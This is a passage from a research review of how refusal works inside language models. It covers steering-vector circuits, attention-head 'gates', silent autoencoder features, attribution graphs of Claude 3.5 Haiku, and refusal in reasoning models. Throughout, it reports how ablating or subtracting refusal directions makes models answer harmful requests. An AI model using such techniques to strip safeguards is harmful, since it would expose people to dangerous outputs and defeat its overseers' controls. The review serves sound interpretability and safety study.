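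The circuits for steering and for instructions also differ. In a search for edges that carry the effect of the instructions, a circuit of 9,776 edges had an N of 101.1% but an F of only 16.9%, so these edges were necessary for the sycophancy but not sufficient. With 99,979 edges, F rose to 76.8%, and the circuit alone kept the sycophancy score at 75.07, close to the usual 80.53. These circuits span the whole network, so their sizes aren't directly comparable with the 2,998 edges after layer 20. Still, finding a small circuit that carries steering doesn't mean that the behaviour itself comes from a small circuit.

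Shih and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in two simpler tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. The steering vector they added at one layer was 77 times as long as the typical natural change there in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering had 54% of the effect of patching natural activations into all the remaining layers in Qwen, and 82% in Llama. When they shortened the vectors to the natural size, the effect fell below 2%. Patching the natural activation into only that layer did no better.

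Refusal in Qwen2.5-7B does better by this standard, because restoring a coordinate to its natural value had a large effect. But Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu didn't repeat the natural replacement for refusal. The equivalent test would swap only the coordinate between a harmful request and a matched harmless one, then swap everything else. Without that test, the gap between 94.2% for refusal and 29.73% for sycophancy could reflect the type of test as much as the behaviour.

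Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, used natural pairs of prompts to study refusal in six models, including Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts in each pair differ by a single word that makes one of them harmful. They identified one group of attention heads that respond to the harmful word and another that write along a refusal direction while the model answers. They then swapped only the first group's outputs between the paired prompts and measured the change in what the second group wrote.

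In Qwen2.5-7B, inserting the outputs from the harmless prompt into the harmful run closed 31.3% of the gap between the two runs. Inserting the outputs from the harmful prompt into the harmless run closed 51.5%. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were 0.7% and 18.2%. The signal was easier to add than to remove in all six models, as we would expect if other components can also supply it. These percentages measure the influence of a small group of heads on what other heads write, so they aren't directly comparable to the 94.2%. But they suggest that, with natural prompts, much of the signal reaches the direction by other routes.

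### Different vectors, much the same circuit

The search for other refusal directions did not establish whether directions that point different ways use different mechanisms. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) investigated this in *What Drives Representation Steering?* by tracing the effects of steering through Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. Between 8% and 11% of the edges after the steering layer recovered 85% of steering's effect on refusal, while the remaining edges recovered almost none of it.

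Three vectors that act at the same layer were compared in the Gemma and Llama models. One is the difference in means. The other two were trained, one to make example answers more likely and the other to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet about 90% or more of the edges in a smaller circuit for one vector also appeared in a larger circuit for another.

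Two circuits can overlap without doing the same job, as Hanna and colleagues had warned. So Cheng and colleagues steered with each vector while letting only another vector's circuit carry the effect. Most of the effect remained, whereas random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of it.

This supports the idea that several directions can lead into the same later computation. A researcher who finds a new direction that controls refusal hasn't necessarily found a new mechanism. But the three vectors aren't fully independent. To train the two learned vectors, the team generated examples of compliance with harmful requests by steering with the difference in means. They also studied only refusal, so steering at that layer may use the same circuit for many behaviours.

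They also examined how steering affects attention. A head's attention scores determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and its values determine what it takes from them. Keeping all scores at their unsteered levels reduced the success of steering by an average of 8.83%, while keeping the values unsteered reduced it by 64%. Steering therefore works mostly by changing what heads take from earlier tokens.

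Ordinary refusals may depend more than steered ones on where attention heads attend. Chu and colleagues selected their first group of heads for shifting attention toward a harmful word, and zeroing those heads' outputs weakened the refusal signal later in the network. Adding a vector halfway through the network could bypass that step. If so, a circuit for steering would leave out part of how the model detects a harmful request.

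### Which components write the direction

Researchers can also look at whole attention layers and feed-forward blocks, rather than individual edges, to find which ones an ablation has to cover. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, from October 2026, does this in Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2. For each model, the team found the layer where ablating the direction from the residual stream was most effective. They then removed the direction from the outputs of individual components before that layer, and dropped components from the intervention one at a time for as long as the effect held.

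Ablating the direction from a selected 28% to 48% of the earlier components kept 88% to 101% of the original effect. Ablating it only from the remaining components rarely stopped refusal in Gemma (1.6% success) and Phi (3.3%), but succeeded more often in Mistral (17.8%) and Qwen (34.6%). The selected components span a range of layers in every model, from layer 8 to 16 in Mistral and from layer 6 to 18 in Qwen, which is further evidence against the location claim.

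In the team's behavioural tests, exempting any one component from the ablation made almost no difference to its effect. They call this redundancy, but as with layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, if one component could cause refusal alone, exempting it should have restored refusal. The result fits better with many components each writing part of a signal that causes refusal only when the total is strong enough.

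The attribution results fit this account. The selected components write only 50% to 63% of the direction, and the other components supply the rest in smaller amounts. Attention layers make the largest individual contributions. Feed-forward blocks generally write along the direction for both harmful and harmless prompts, so they do less to separate the two.

The selected set is one of several that work. The team repeated the selection, choosing at random whenever several components seemed equally dispensable. In each model, 8 to 12 components appeared every time and another 3 to 9 appeared only in some runs, with little change in the effect. Components outside the selected set may still contribute to ordinary refusals.

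A smaller intervention can also do less damage. In Phi-4-mini, ablating the direction from all earlier components lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test by 22.4 percentage points. Ablating only part of the vector, and only from the selected components, lowered it by about 2 points. Phi-4-mini evidently uses information along this direction for much more than refusal.

### How much of the vector matters

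The same study reports that about half of the entries in the refusal vector account for most of its effect. The team kept the largest entries, enough to make up 95% of the vector's squared length, and ablated only along those. With the selected components, this used 51% to 54% of the entries and retained 86% to 99% of the original effect. The team concludes that the direction is partly aligned with the individual dimensions of the residual stream.

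A calculation casts doubt on that conclusion. In a random vector whose entries follow a normal distribution, the largest 55% of entries make up about 95% of the squared length. The refusal vectors are only slightly more concentrated than that. For its main control, the team rotated the refusal vector at random and repeated the test, and ablation then had little effect. But the team did not rotate the activations as well, so each rotated vector was just a random direction, and ablating a random direction normally does little.

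Cheng and colleagues chose which entries to keep by their estimated effect on next-token predictions instead of their size, and could discard many more. Steering kept most of its effect with 85% of the entries set to zero in Gemma-2-2B, 88% in Qwen3-8B and 96% in Llama-3.2-3B. At high sparsity, the three kinds of vector also shared more of their remaining entries than expected by chance.

Removing refusal again differs from causing it in the most extreme case, where only 9 of the 3,072 entries in Llama's difference-in-means vector are left. Subtracting this reduced vector led to harmful answers on 82.7% of prompts in one test set, compared with 87.2% for the full vector. But adding it made the model refuse only 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 97% for the full vector. So a few entries can be enough to disrupt refusal in this model but not to produce it.

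## Attention heads and features that carry refusal across layers

A component that contributes little to refusal directly can still matter if later components depend on its output. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for attention heads like this in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using 120 prompt pairs per model. Each pair matches a sensitive prompt with a similar harmless one. The sensitive prompts are about politically censored topics for Qwen and are harmful requests for the other two models.

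In Frank's account of Qwen3-8B, a signal that separates sensitive from harmless prompts forms at layers 15 and 16. One head at layer 17, called the gate, picks up this signal and starts the process, and later heads, mainly at layers 22 and 23, amplify a signal toward refusal. The gate attends to the sensitive word in sensitive prompts and to punctuation in harmless ones. These later heads attend mostly to formatting tokens, so they seem to build on an existing signal instead of processing the request again.

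### Why direct contributions miss the gate

The simplest way to rank heads is by how much each one's output directly favours the words of a refusal. If h is the vector a head writes, its direct contribution is roughly

h · (u_refusal − u_answer)

where the two u vectors are the output matrix's vectors for refusal words and for the first word of an ordinary answer. This measure, direct logit attribution, ignores everything that later layers do with h.

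Ranking heads by direct contribution can miss a head that causes refusal through later heads. Suppose a gate head writes 1 unit along a direction that the output matrix ignores, and five later heads read that unit and each write 2 units toward refusal. The gate's direct contribution is 0 and the later heads' is 10, but removing the gate removes all 10 units. In Qwen3-8B, the gate ranked only 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct contribution. Counting the heads that write OLMo-3's refusal direction can miss gates for the same reason.

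Frank found the gate by patching. For ten heads that had scored well on an earlier test, Frank swapped each head's output between the sensitive and harmless prompts of a pair. The experiment measured how unlikely the model was to give its answer to the harmless prompt, using the average negative log-probability per token. This value is higher after the sensitive prompt than after the harmless one, and the difference is the gap. A head's necessity is the share of the gap that closes when its harmless output is put into the sensitive run, and its sufficiency is the share that opens when its sensitive output is put into the harmless run.

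For the knockout test, Frank set the gate's output to zero and measured how much selected later heads still contributed toward refusal.

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads suppressed by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

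The effects are small. If the gap in Qwen were 2 units, swapping the gate's output would close it by 0.023. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since none of 10,000 random reassignments of signs gave the gate as strong a combined score. But Frank patched only ten of Qwen's heads, so another head could be a better candidate.

The patching measure is also affected by changes of topic, not just by refusal. An answer about a harmless topic becomes less likely when the question is about a different topic, whether or not the model refuses. A head that only passes on the topic word could therefore appear both necessary and sufficient, and the gate does attend to that word. This matters most for Qwen, which refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts without intervention.

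The knockout test measures refusal more directly because it tracks what later heads write toward refusal words. Yet in each model, one later head wrote more toward refusal after the knockout. In Qwen, this increase cancelled about 30% of the combined decrease in the other five heads. In Phi, the head whose contribution increased was the one Frank identifies as the top amplifier. In a smaller test on Qwen, knocking out the gate reduced later contributions by 10.5%, compared with an average of 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths. The gate has a larger effect than a typical head, but the later heads don't depend on it alone.

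Feed-forward blocks provide another route, supplying about 23% of the direct contribution in Qwen on varied prompts and about 61% on single-topic prompts. On a related measure, swapping the outputs of the most influential blocks had a larger effect than swapping the gate's output.

### From internal signals to complete answers

Frank also tested whether changing these heads alters what Phi-4-mini writes. An automated count covered 30 answers per condition, and human raters later judged 33 answers in each of six conditions.

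| Heads changed | Refusals, automated count | Refusals, human raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 33 of 33 |
| Gate alone | 30 of 30 | 32 of 33 |
| Group at layer 13 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 33 |
| Group at layer 16 | not reported | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across layers | not reported | 8 of 33 |
| 26 heads across layers | 18 of 30 | 14 of 33 |

Changing the gate alone did almost nothing, and refusal fell sharply only when the intervention covered heads in several layers. This is good evidence against the location claim in Phi. Changing ten heads had more effect than changing 26, possibly because the larger group includes heads that reduce refusal. There was no control that changed ten random heads, so part of the drop could come from general disruption.

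In Gemma-2-2B, changing all the selected groups of heads together reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29. Across 96 human-rated cases in Phi, the change in a measure of the internal signal had no clear relation to whether the model refused, after Frank controlled for differences between conditions.

Adding the gate's output may be more effective at causing refusal than removing the gate is at preventing it. When Frank wrote the requests in a cipher, Phi mostly treated them as puzzles and never refused. When Frank inserted the gate's output from the plain version of each request, an automated check counted 58 refusals in 120 answers. The same experiment produced no refusals in Qwen, even with ten heads, but Qwen rarely refused the plain versions either. Chu and colleagues similarly found that a harm signal was easier to add than to remove.

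Frank screened nine more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found candidate heads with necessity between 1.0% and 4.7%. These screens didn't include the knockout test. In Llama-3.3-70B, two screening methods identified different heads, at layers 77 and 26, so the choice of method can determine which head looks like the gate.

### Features that stay silent until others are removed

In the earlier example of redundancy, two layers both write toward refusal on every harmful request. A backup can also be silent in ordinary runs. Suppose feature A has an activation of 4 on harmful requests, and feature B's activation is

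max(0, 3 − A)

so B is normally 0. If the model refuses whenever either activation exceeds 2, ablating A raises B to 3 and the model still refuses. A researcher who looks only at ordinary runs would conclude that B has nothing to do with refusal.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found evidence of such features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for sets of sparse autoencoder features whose ablation turns a refusal into a harmful answer, in three stages:

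1. They computed a difference-in-means direction and collected the features in each layer that point most nearly the same way. They lengthened this list until ablating the features ended the refusal.
2. They went through the list in random blocks of five, keeping a block if it made enough difference to the probability that the answer begins with "I".
3. They trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts using single features and pairs of features, then added features that behaved like those already found.

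The classifier in the third stage is a factorization machine, whose prediction is

w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ) xᵢxⱼ

where xᵢ is the activation of feature i and the last sum runs over all pairs. Each feature has its own short vector v, and the dot product of two such vectors measures how the two features interact.

After the second stage, the search had found 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Ablating them led to harmful answers on 70% of 861 prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features led to harmful answers on no prompts in Llama and five in Gemma.

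Many of the features that seemed critical had zero activation on the prompts in question (77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma). When Prakash and colleagues left these features out of the ablation, the number of harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Since ablating a feature that stays at zero changes nothing, these features must have become active once the others were ablated. The team confirmed this by recording their activations after ablating only the features that were active at the start.

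Stopping refusal can therefore require removing many more features than a model normally uses to refuse. By this count, only 33 of Llama's 110 features were active in the refusals they were supposed to explain.

It is less clear that the silent features are backup detectors of harm. In Llama, 74% of them became active on the template's tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that begins the text. This marker comes before the request, so its activations can't contain information about the request. Features that become active there must be responding to the ablation itself rather than detecting harm a second time. They can still affect refusal, because later tokens attend to the marker. In Gemma, the silent features became active on a wider range of tokens, so some of them could be responding to the request.

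Steering shows that at least some of these features can influence refusal. Raising them on the first token made Gemma call meditation potentially harmful, and at higher values Gemma refused to discuss it. Llama produced garbled text that repeated "no".

The two models also differ in how the features depend on one another. Ablating only the features from the third stage produced harmful answers in 330 of 372 cases in Llama but in only 8 cases in Gemma. In both models, it is unclear what the features represent. Most of their automatic labels refer to programming or punctuation. When annotators judged which kinds of harm a sample of Llama's features represented, their answers matched the features' activations only 13% of the time. Prakash and colleagues cite evidence that two autoencoders trained from different starting points share only about 30% of their features. Another autoencoder might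 therefore divide the same mechanism into a different number of active and silent parts.

### Two components in Gemma-2-9B

A model could also have separate mechanisms for different kinds of refusal, all active in ordinary runs. The November 2026 study *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* argues that this is true of Gemma-2-9B, based on one direction for harmful requests (content safety) and another for questions about the model itself (self-reference). The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.25. The content-safety direction has a similarity of 0.68 with the difference-in-means direction that researchers normally call the refusal direction, but the self-reference direction has only 0.24, so little of it lies along that direction.

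The study ablated the 250 sparse autoencoder features most closely tied to each component, at three of the model's 42 layers. A judge model then rated the answers' compliance from 0 to 5. The table shows the average increase in this rating on the requests that match each component.

| Layer | Content-safety features removed | Self-reference features removed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| 20 | +0.85 | +0.20 |
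| 31 | +0.75 | +0.20 |

Gemma could have two circuits that each produce refusal independently, or two detectors that feed one shared refusal mechanism. The study favours the two-circuit explanation because the components have different effects at different depths.

Two detectors that feed a shared mechanism can also sit at different depths, so that inference doesn't follow. If Gemma detects questions about itself by layer 9 and harmful requests by layer 20, ablation would give roughly this table under either explanation. The explanations differ on whether the two paths meet later. If they do, a late ablation aimed at one kind of refusal should also weaken the other.

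The result at layer 31 fits a shared mechanism better. Removing the content-safety features there raised compliance with self-reference requests by 0.65, almost as much as with harmful requests. At layer 20, the increase for self-reference requests was only 0.05. The study's explanation is that layer 31 produces the language of refusal. But if the same features help produce that language for both kinds of request, the two circuits share at least that stage.

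Another experiment in the study suggests a shared late stage. When the difference in means for harmful requests at layer 20 was added to questions about the model's instructions, the model still refused most of them, but its wording changed. The rate of phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while a random direction of equal size gave at most 2.2. Later layers can therefore use the harm signal to word a refusal that began for another reason, which is similar to the shared core of refusal features that Joad and colleagues suggest.

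None of this is conclusive, because each ablation result comes from about 20 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the increase of 0.65 runs from 0.05 to 1.35. For the self-reference features at layer 20, it runs from −0.15 to 0.55, so their effect on compliance might be zero. The two lists of 250 features could also overlap more at layer 31 than at layer 20. A better test would use more prompts and the method of Cheng and colleagues, letting one component's effect pass only through the connections that carry the other's. If the model still refused, the two components would share a circuit.

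### How attribution graphs work

Researchers at Anthropic built a method for tracing how one feature leads to another on a single prompt (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*).

The method begins with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input instead of rebuilding an activation. Its features can therefore stand in for the block's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer n is

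ŷₙ = D₁ₙ a₁ + D₂ₙ a₂ + … + Dₙₙ aₙ

where aₖ lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and Dₖₙ converts them into a contribution at layer n. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalizes active features, so most stay inactive.

To study one prompt, the researchers replace the feed-forward blocks with these features and add whatever the features fail to predict as separate error nodes. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine which tokens each head draws on, at their values in the original run. With these and the rescaling steps fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

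activation of s × weight from s to t

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the next token.

Suppose a feature for dangerous chemicals has an activation of 4 and connects to a feature for harmful requests with a weight of 0.5. It then contributes 2 to the harmful-requests feature's input. If a feature for user requests contributes 1.5 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total input is 4. The graph explains the seven-eighths that comes from the two features, but not the one-eighth that comes from the error node.

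A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts and group similar features by hand. The simplified graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they change features in that model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### Refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. One prompt asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model refuses because mixing the two produces a toxic gas, but it will write an advertisement for either product alone.

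In the graph, the words for the two chemicals activate features about the danger of mixing them. These and features for a user's request activate general harmful-request features, then refusal features, and finally features that favour the opening "I" of "I apologize".

The team tested this account by setting groups of features to negative values two or three times their normal size. Suppressing the features about mixing chemicals weakened the later steps, and the model wrote the advertisement. Suppressing the general harmful-request features also stopped the refusal, but the model wrote a safety warning instead of an advertisement. The specific knowledge of the danger could still shape the answer without going through the general features.

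Lindsey and colleagues then looked for features that recur across 200 harmful prompts. Several dozen consistently influenced refusals and were strongly connected to one another. Features for particular kinds of harm, such as blackmail or assassination, feed general features that respond to many harmful requests. The bottleneck hypothesis predicts this pattern for the early steps.

The recurring features form several loose groups according to what they write, which the team takes as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier. But the grouping is weak evidence against a shared direction, because features that write mostly different things can each write a little along the same direction, and those contributions can add up.

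The team also suggests that the model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects them to refusal. They observe that transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. But a transcoder learns features for what appears often in its training text, and pretraining text contains few refusals. The scarcity of refusal features may therefore reflect how the transcoders were trained more than when the model learned to refuse.

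Haiku uses a different mechanism to decline questions it can't answer. Features for "can't answer" are active by default when the model is acting as an assistant, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model declines when asked which sport an invented person plays, but it guessed a sport, such as chess, when the team activated the known-answer features. In this account, the model refuses a harmful request only if something triggers the refusal, but it declines for lack of knowledge by default. The two mechanisms could still converge later in the model, as the shared direction that Son and colleagues found would suggest. The account is incomplete, because activating the "unknown name" features for a famous athlete didn't make the model decline.

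In a third case, refusal began partway through an answer, where measurements at the decision tokens would miss it. The team gave Haiku a disguised request for bomb-making instructions. The model didn't piece the request together before answering, and its harmful-request features became strongly active only after it had restated the request in its own words. It refused at the start of the next sentence.

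Features that mark a new sentence seemed to help trigger this refusal. The model refused directly when the team suppressed these features and held the attention patterns fixed, but it kept complying when the team let the attention patterns change. The new-sentence features therefore affect refusal largely by changing where later heads attend, which an attribution graph doesn't trace.

### What the graphs leave unexplained

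How much of the computation the graphs miss depends on the measure. Haiku's largest transcoder, with 30 million features, had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. For an 18-layer research model, the error was 11.5% with 10 million features. Ameisen and colleagues also scored complete graphs for the research model. Completeness, the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from sources other than error nodes, averaged 0.80. The replacement score, the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's words through features alone, averaged 0.61.

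By these measures, about 20% of the relevant input and 39% of the influence on the output are unexplained. Simplifying a graph leaves more unexplained. In one example, a graph reduced to 55 nodes had a completeness of 0.70. These scores come from ordinary text in a smaller model, so they are only a rough guide to refusal in Haiku, where the reconstruction error is nearly twice as large.

The unexplained share can also be much higher for a particular prompt. When given a scrambled-text request for malware, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see refusal features at the start of the answer but couldn't trace what had activated them. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

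The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain them, and the scores don't count this omission. A graph of Qwen3-8B could show information about a sensitive word reaching later tokens through Frank's gate, but not why the gate attends to that word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on harmless ones.

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the order of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a small logical network whose workings are known. The transcoder can replace a multi-step chain with a sum of single-step contributions that gives the same output, and the penalty on active features can favor this. A gate that triggers amplifiers could then look like several early features acting directly on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues describe a milder version, in which a chain of seven features about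 Copenhagen in separate layers became a set of features at layer 1. The layer at which a feature appears in a graph built from these transcoders is therefore poor evidence about where the model computes refusal.

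## Models that reason before they answer

An ordinary chat model starts its answer right after the request, while a reasoning model first writes a passage of reasoning, often hundreds of words long. Every token it writes becomes input for the next one, so the model processes its own reasoning in much the same way as the user's text.

A model's written reasoning gives it a second way to refuse. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request by writing "I should decline this" in its reasoning. If a researcher subtracts the refusal direction at one layer, that sentence is still in the input, and later layers can compute a new refusal signal from it. Even if the researcher erases the direction at every layer, the model may follow the sentence as an instruction, as the edited Llama-2 7B may have followed its system prompt.

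Written reasoning also makes a common measurement less useful. Many experiments score refusal by the probability that the first token opens a refusal, but in a reasoning model that token begins the reasoning. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that the last layers favour openings such as "Okay" whether the model eventually refuses or complies. The paper treats this as suppression of refusal, but a simpler explanation is that reasoning is unlikely to begin with "Sorry", whatever the answer will be.

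### The same starting point, different outcomes

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested whether the outcome is settled before the reasoning begins. Each model wrote five passages of reasoning for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, then five answers from each passage. A judge model scored the answers from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. The table shows the average standard deviation of the scores across all answers to a request and across answers that share the same reasoning.

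| Model | All answers to a request | Answers with the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The activations at the end of the request are identical in all 25 runs. They can affect how likely refusal is, but they can't explain why one run ends in refusal and another in compliance. That difference must come from the words the model samples in each run.

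In GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning almost completely determines whether the model refuses. The drop in spread in the other models is harder to interpret, because five answers tend to vary less than 25 even if the reasoning has no effect. But for some requests, one passage of reasoning always led to refusal and another always led to compliance, which is hard to explain by chance.

The team studied 32 such requests in each of two models by keeping the start of the reasoning and having the model rewrite the rest. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome. Of two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning, one could lead to refusal in all 15 continuations and the other to compliance in almost all of them. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on the outputs of the same larger model. In GPT-OSS-20B,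 the outcome became predictable more gradually. The team chose these requests because the reasoning strongly affected whether the model refused, so the results don't show how often the first sentence determines the outcome in general.

### Steering with the reasoning fixed, removed or rewritten

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of steering and written reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. They computed a difference-in-means direction at the last template token before the reasoning, then subtracted it at every token position in one layer. The last column of the table is for an example explained below.

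| Reasoning | Steering during the answer | Compliance | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% | 7 |
| Original | Yes | 39% | 2 |
| Removed | Yes | 70% | −1 |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% | −4 |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% | 1 |

Steering the model while keeping its original reasoning measures the direct effect, because the words can't change. This reversed refusal in 39% of cases, or 43% with a direction taken from the end of the reasoning. Giving the rewritten reasoning to an unsteered model measures the indirect effect, which travels only through the words, and the model complied in 48% of cases. The two effects add up to 87 percentage points, close to the 94% compliance when both effects are present. Removing the original reasoning raised the 39% figure to 70%, which suggests that the reasoning had helped maintain refusal.

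Yang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning actively counteracts steering and partly rebuilds the refusal signal. But adding independent effects together can produce the same pattern. Suppose the request adds 4 to a refusal score, the original reasoning adds 3, the rewritten reasoning subtracts 3, and steering subtracts 5. The last column of the table gives the totals, and compliance rises as the total falls. In this example, the original reasoning adds 3 with or without steering, so it doesn't respond to the intervention.

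The experiment also lacks a control, because the paper doesn't report how often the model complies without reasoning or steering. If removing the reasoning weakens refusal by itself, steering explains less of the 70%. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) cut short the same model's reasoning without steering it and found that it refused more harmful requests. But their tests weren't limited to requests that the model normally refuses, so they can't fully replace the missing control.

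Yin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict refusal from the activations and applied it throughout the reasoning. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high for most of the reasoning, then fell sharply at the last tokens before the answer. The team linked this drop to a small group of attention heads, and disabling some of them brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%.

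The high scores during the reasoning may reflect recognition of harm more than a commitment to refuse. The classifier learned from refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so it could have been detecting either harm or refusal. Still, the results suggest that reasoning supports refusal on the requests Yang and colleagues selected, while in models that often comply, something at the end of the reasoning makes refusal less likely.

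In the steering experiment, each compliance rate comes from the layer that worked best on the 100 test requests, and the classifier that judged the answers agreed with human labels on 86% of a separate set of 50. The differences among the rates of 39%, 43% and 48% may therefore not be real, but the increases from 39% to 70% and 94% are too large to dismiss.

In the published examples, the original reasoning also didn't always support refusal. In both examples where the model complied with its original reasoning left in place, that reasoning had already covered how to carry out the request before steering. Steering may succeed most often in such cases. In one of the two examples, the final answer describes some methods in general terms and then recommends learning about security instead, so it is debatable whether the model complied.

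### Whether one direction still controls the outcome

Yang and colleagues take their results as evidence that a single direction alone doesn't mediate refusal in reasoning models. But intervening on one direction reversed refusal in 94% of cases when the intervention covered both the model's reasoning and its answer. Arditi and colleagues also intervened on every token their models generated. By the same standard, the control claim holds about as well in this model as in many ordinary chat models.

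The 39% result doesn't contradict this, because keeping the original reasoning leaves text from an earlier, unsteered run in the input. The intervention therefore covers only part of the process. The result does show that changing the activations may not be enough once the model has written its reasoning.

It is less clear whether the refusals pass through the direction. With the original reasoning in place, the model still refused 61 of the 100 requests under steering. The reasoning might cause refusal by another route, or it might raise the coordinate again in layers after the steered one. If it raises the coordinate again, the direction could still be a bottleneck for signals from both the request and the reasoning. Researchers could test this by keeping the original reasoning and ablating the direction at every layer. If the model still refused, the reasoning would have a route to refusal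 that doesn't need the direction.

Even 94% control doesn't prove that the direction belongs to the model's refusal mechanism. In this model, a small change to the first sentence of the reasoning can determine the outcome. A direction that only makes the model more likely to start a task might change that sentence, which could then change the outcome through the text that follows.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* offers some evidence on whether written reasons act through the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B. An argument that a harmless request was dangerous made the model refuse in all 7 cases. An argument that a harmful request was acceptable made it comply in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test.

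As the arguments for compliance became stronger, the refusal coordinate moved toward compliance, but about one in five random directions shifted at least as much. The experiment shows that written arguments can change the outcome, but it gives little reason to think they do so through this direction.

### A failed search in GPT-OSS-20B

Reblitz-Richardson ablated three directions in GPT-OSS-20B and tested each on requests that hadn't been used to find it. The end-of-prompt direction turned only 4% of refusals into coherent compliance, and the direction from the last reasoning token produced no coherent compliance. The direction averaged over the whole reasoning removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the text incoherent. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no single direction removes refusal in this model.

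Three failures don't prove that no such direction exists. Averaging activations gives only a few candidates in a space with thousands of dimensions, and gradient descent might find a direction that averaging misses. The result also depends on how the model is modified. In OLMo-3, erasing the refusal direction from one layer's activations increased refusals, but editing the model's weights to stop components from writing that direction eliminated refusals.

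Two other studies found more effective directions in GPT-OSS-20B. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, ablating an end-of-prompt direction left 7.0% of requests counted as refused, and ablating a direction averaged over the reasoning left 3.5%.

Those figures make the ablation look more successful than it was. The study appears to average the scores for each request and count the request as refused only if the average is below 0.4. A request can therefore count as answered even if many of its outputs never finish. On 24 requests that all the tested models normally refuse, 39.9% of outputs didn't finish after the end-of-prompt direction was ablated. Some got stuck in loops or became gibberish.

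Ablating the direction averaged over the reasoning left only 4.1% of outputs unfinished on the same requests. The average compliance score was 0.52, so ablation often led to compliance but was far from completely effective. Ablating this kind of direction also typically lowered the four models' scores on general reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value, so the direction evidently carries information that the models use for other tasks.

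*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) provides clearer evidence that a controlling direction exists. They subtracted a difference-in-means direction at one layer in GPT-OSS-20B and two other mixture-of-experts models. Across three choices of system prompt, the models then fully answered 65% to 95% of 100 harmful requests. The judge put incoherent text in a separate category, so broken output can't explain the result.

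Part of the disagreement may come from using subtraction instead of ablation, since subtraction can push the coordinate below zero. The prompts and the rules for choosing a direction also differed. The failed search is still evidence that the standard method is unreliable in GPT-OSS-20B, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a direction that can control refusal.

A controlling direction may still combine contributions from many parts of the model. Marbut and colleagues computed directions from the outputs of individual experts. Steering with one expert's direction had 78% of the full direction's effect on average when the team could choose where to apply it, but only 54% at the location used for the full direction. The 78% doesn't mean that one expert normally supplies most of the refusal signal, because choosing among many experts and locations gives more chances to find a combination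 that works.

### Following instructions planted in the input

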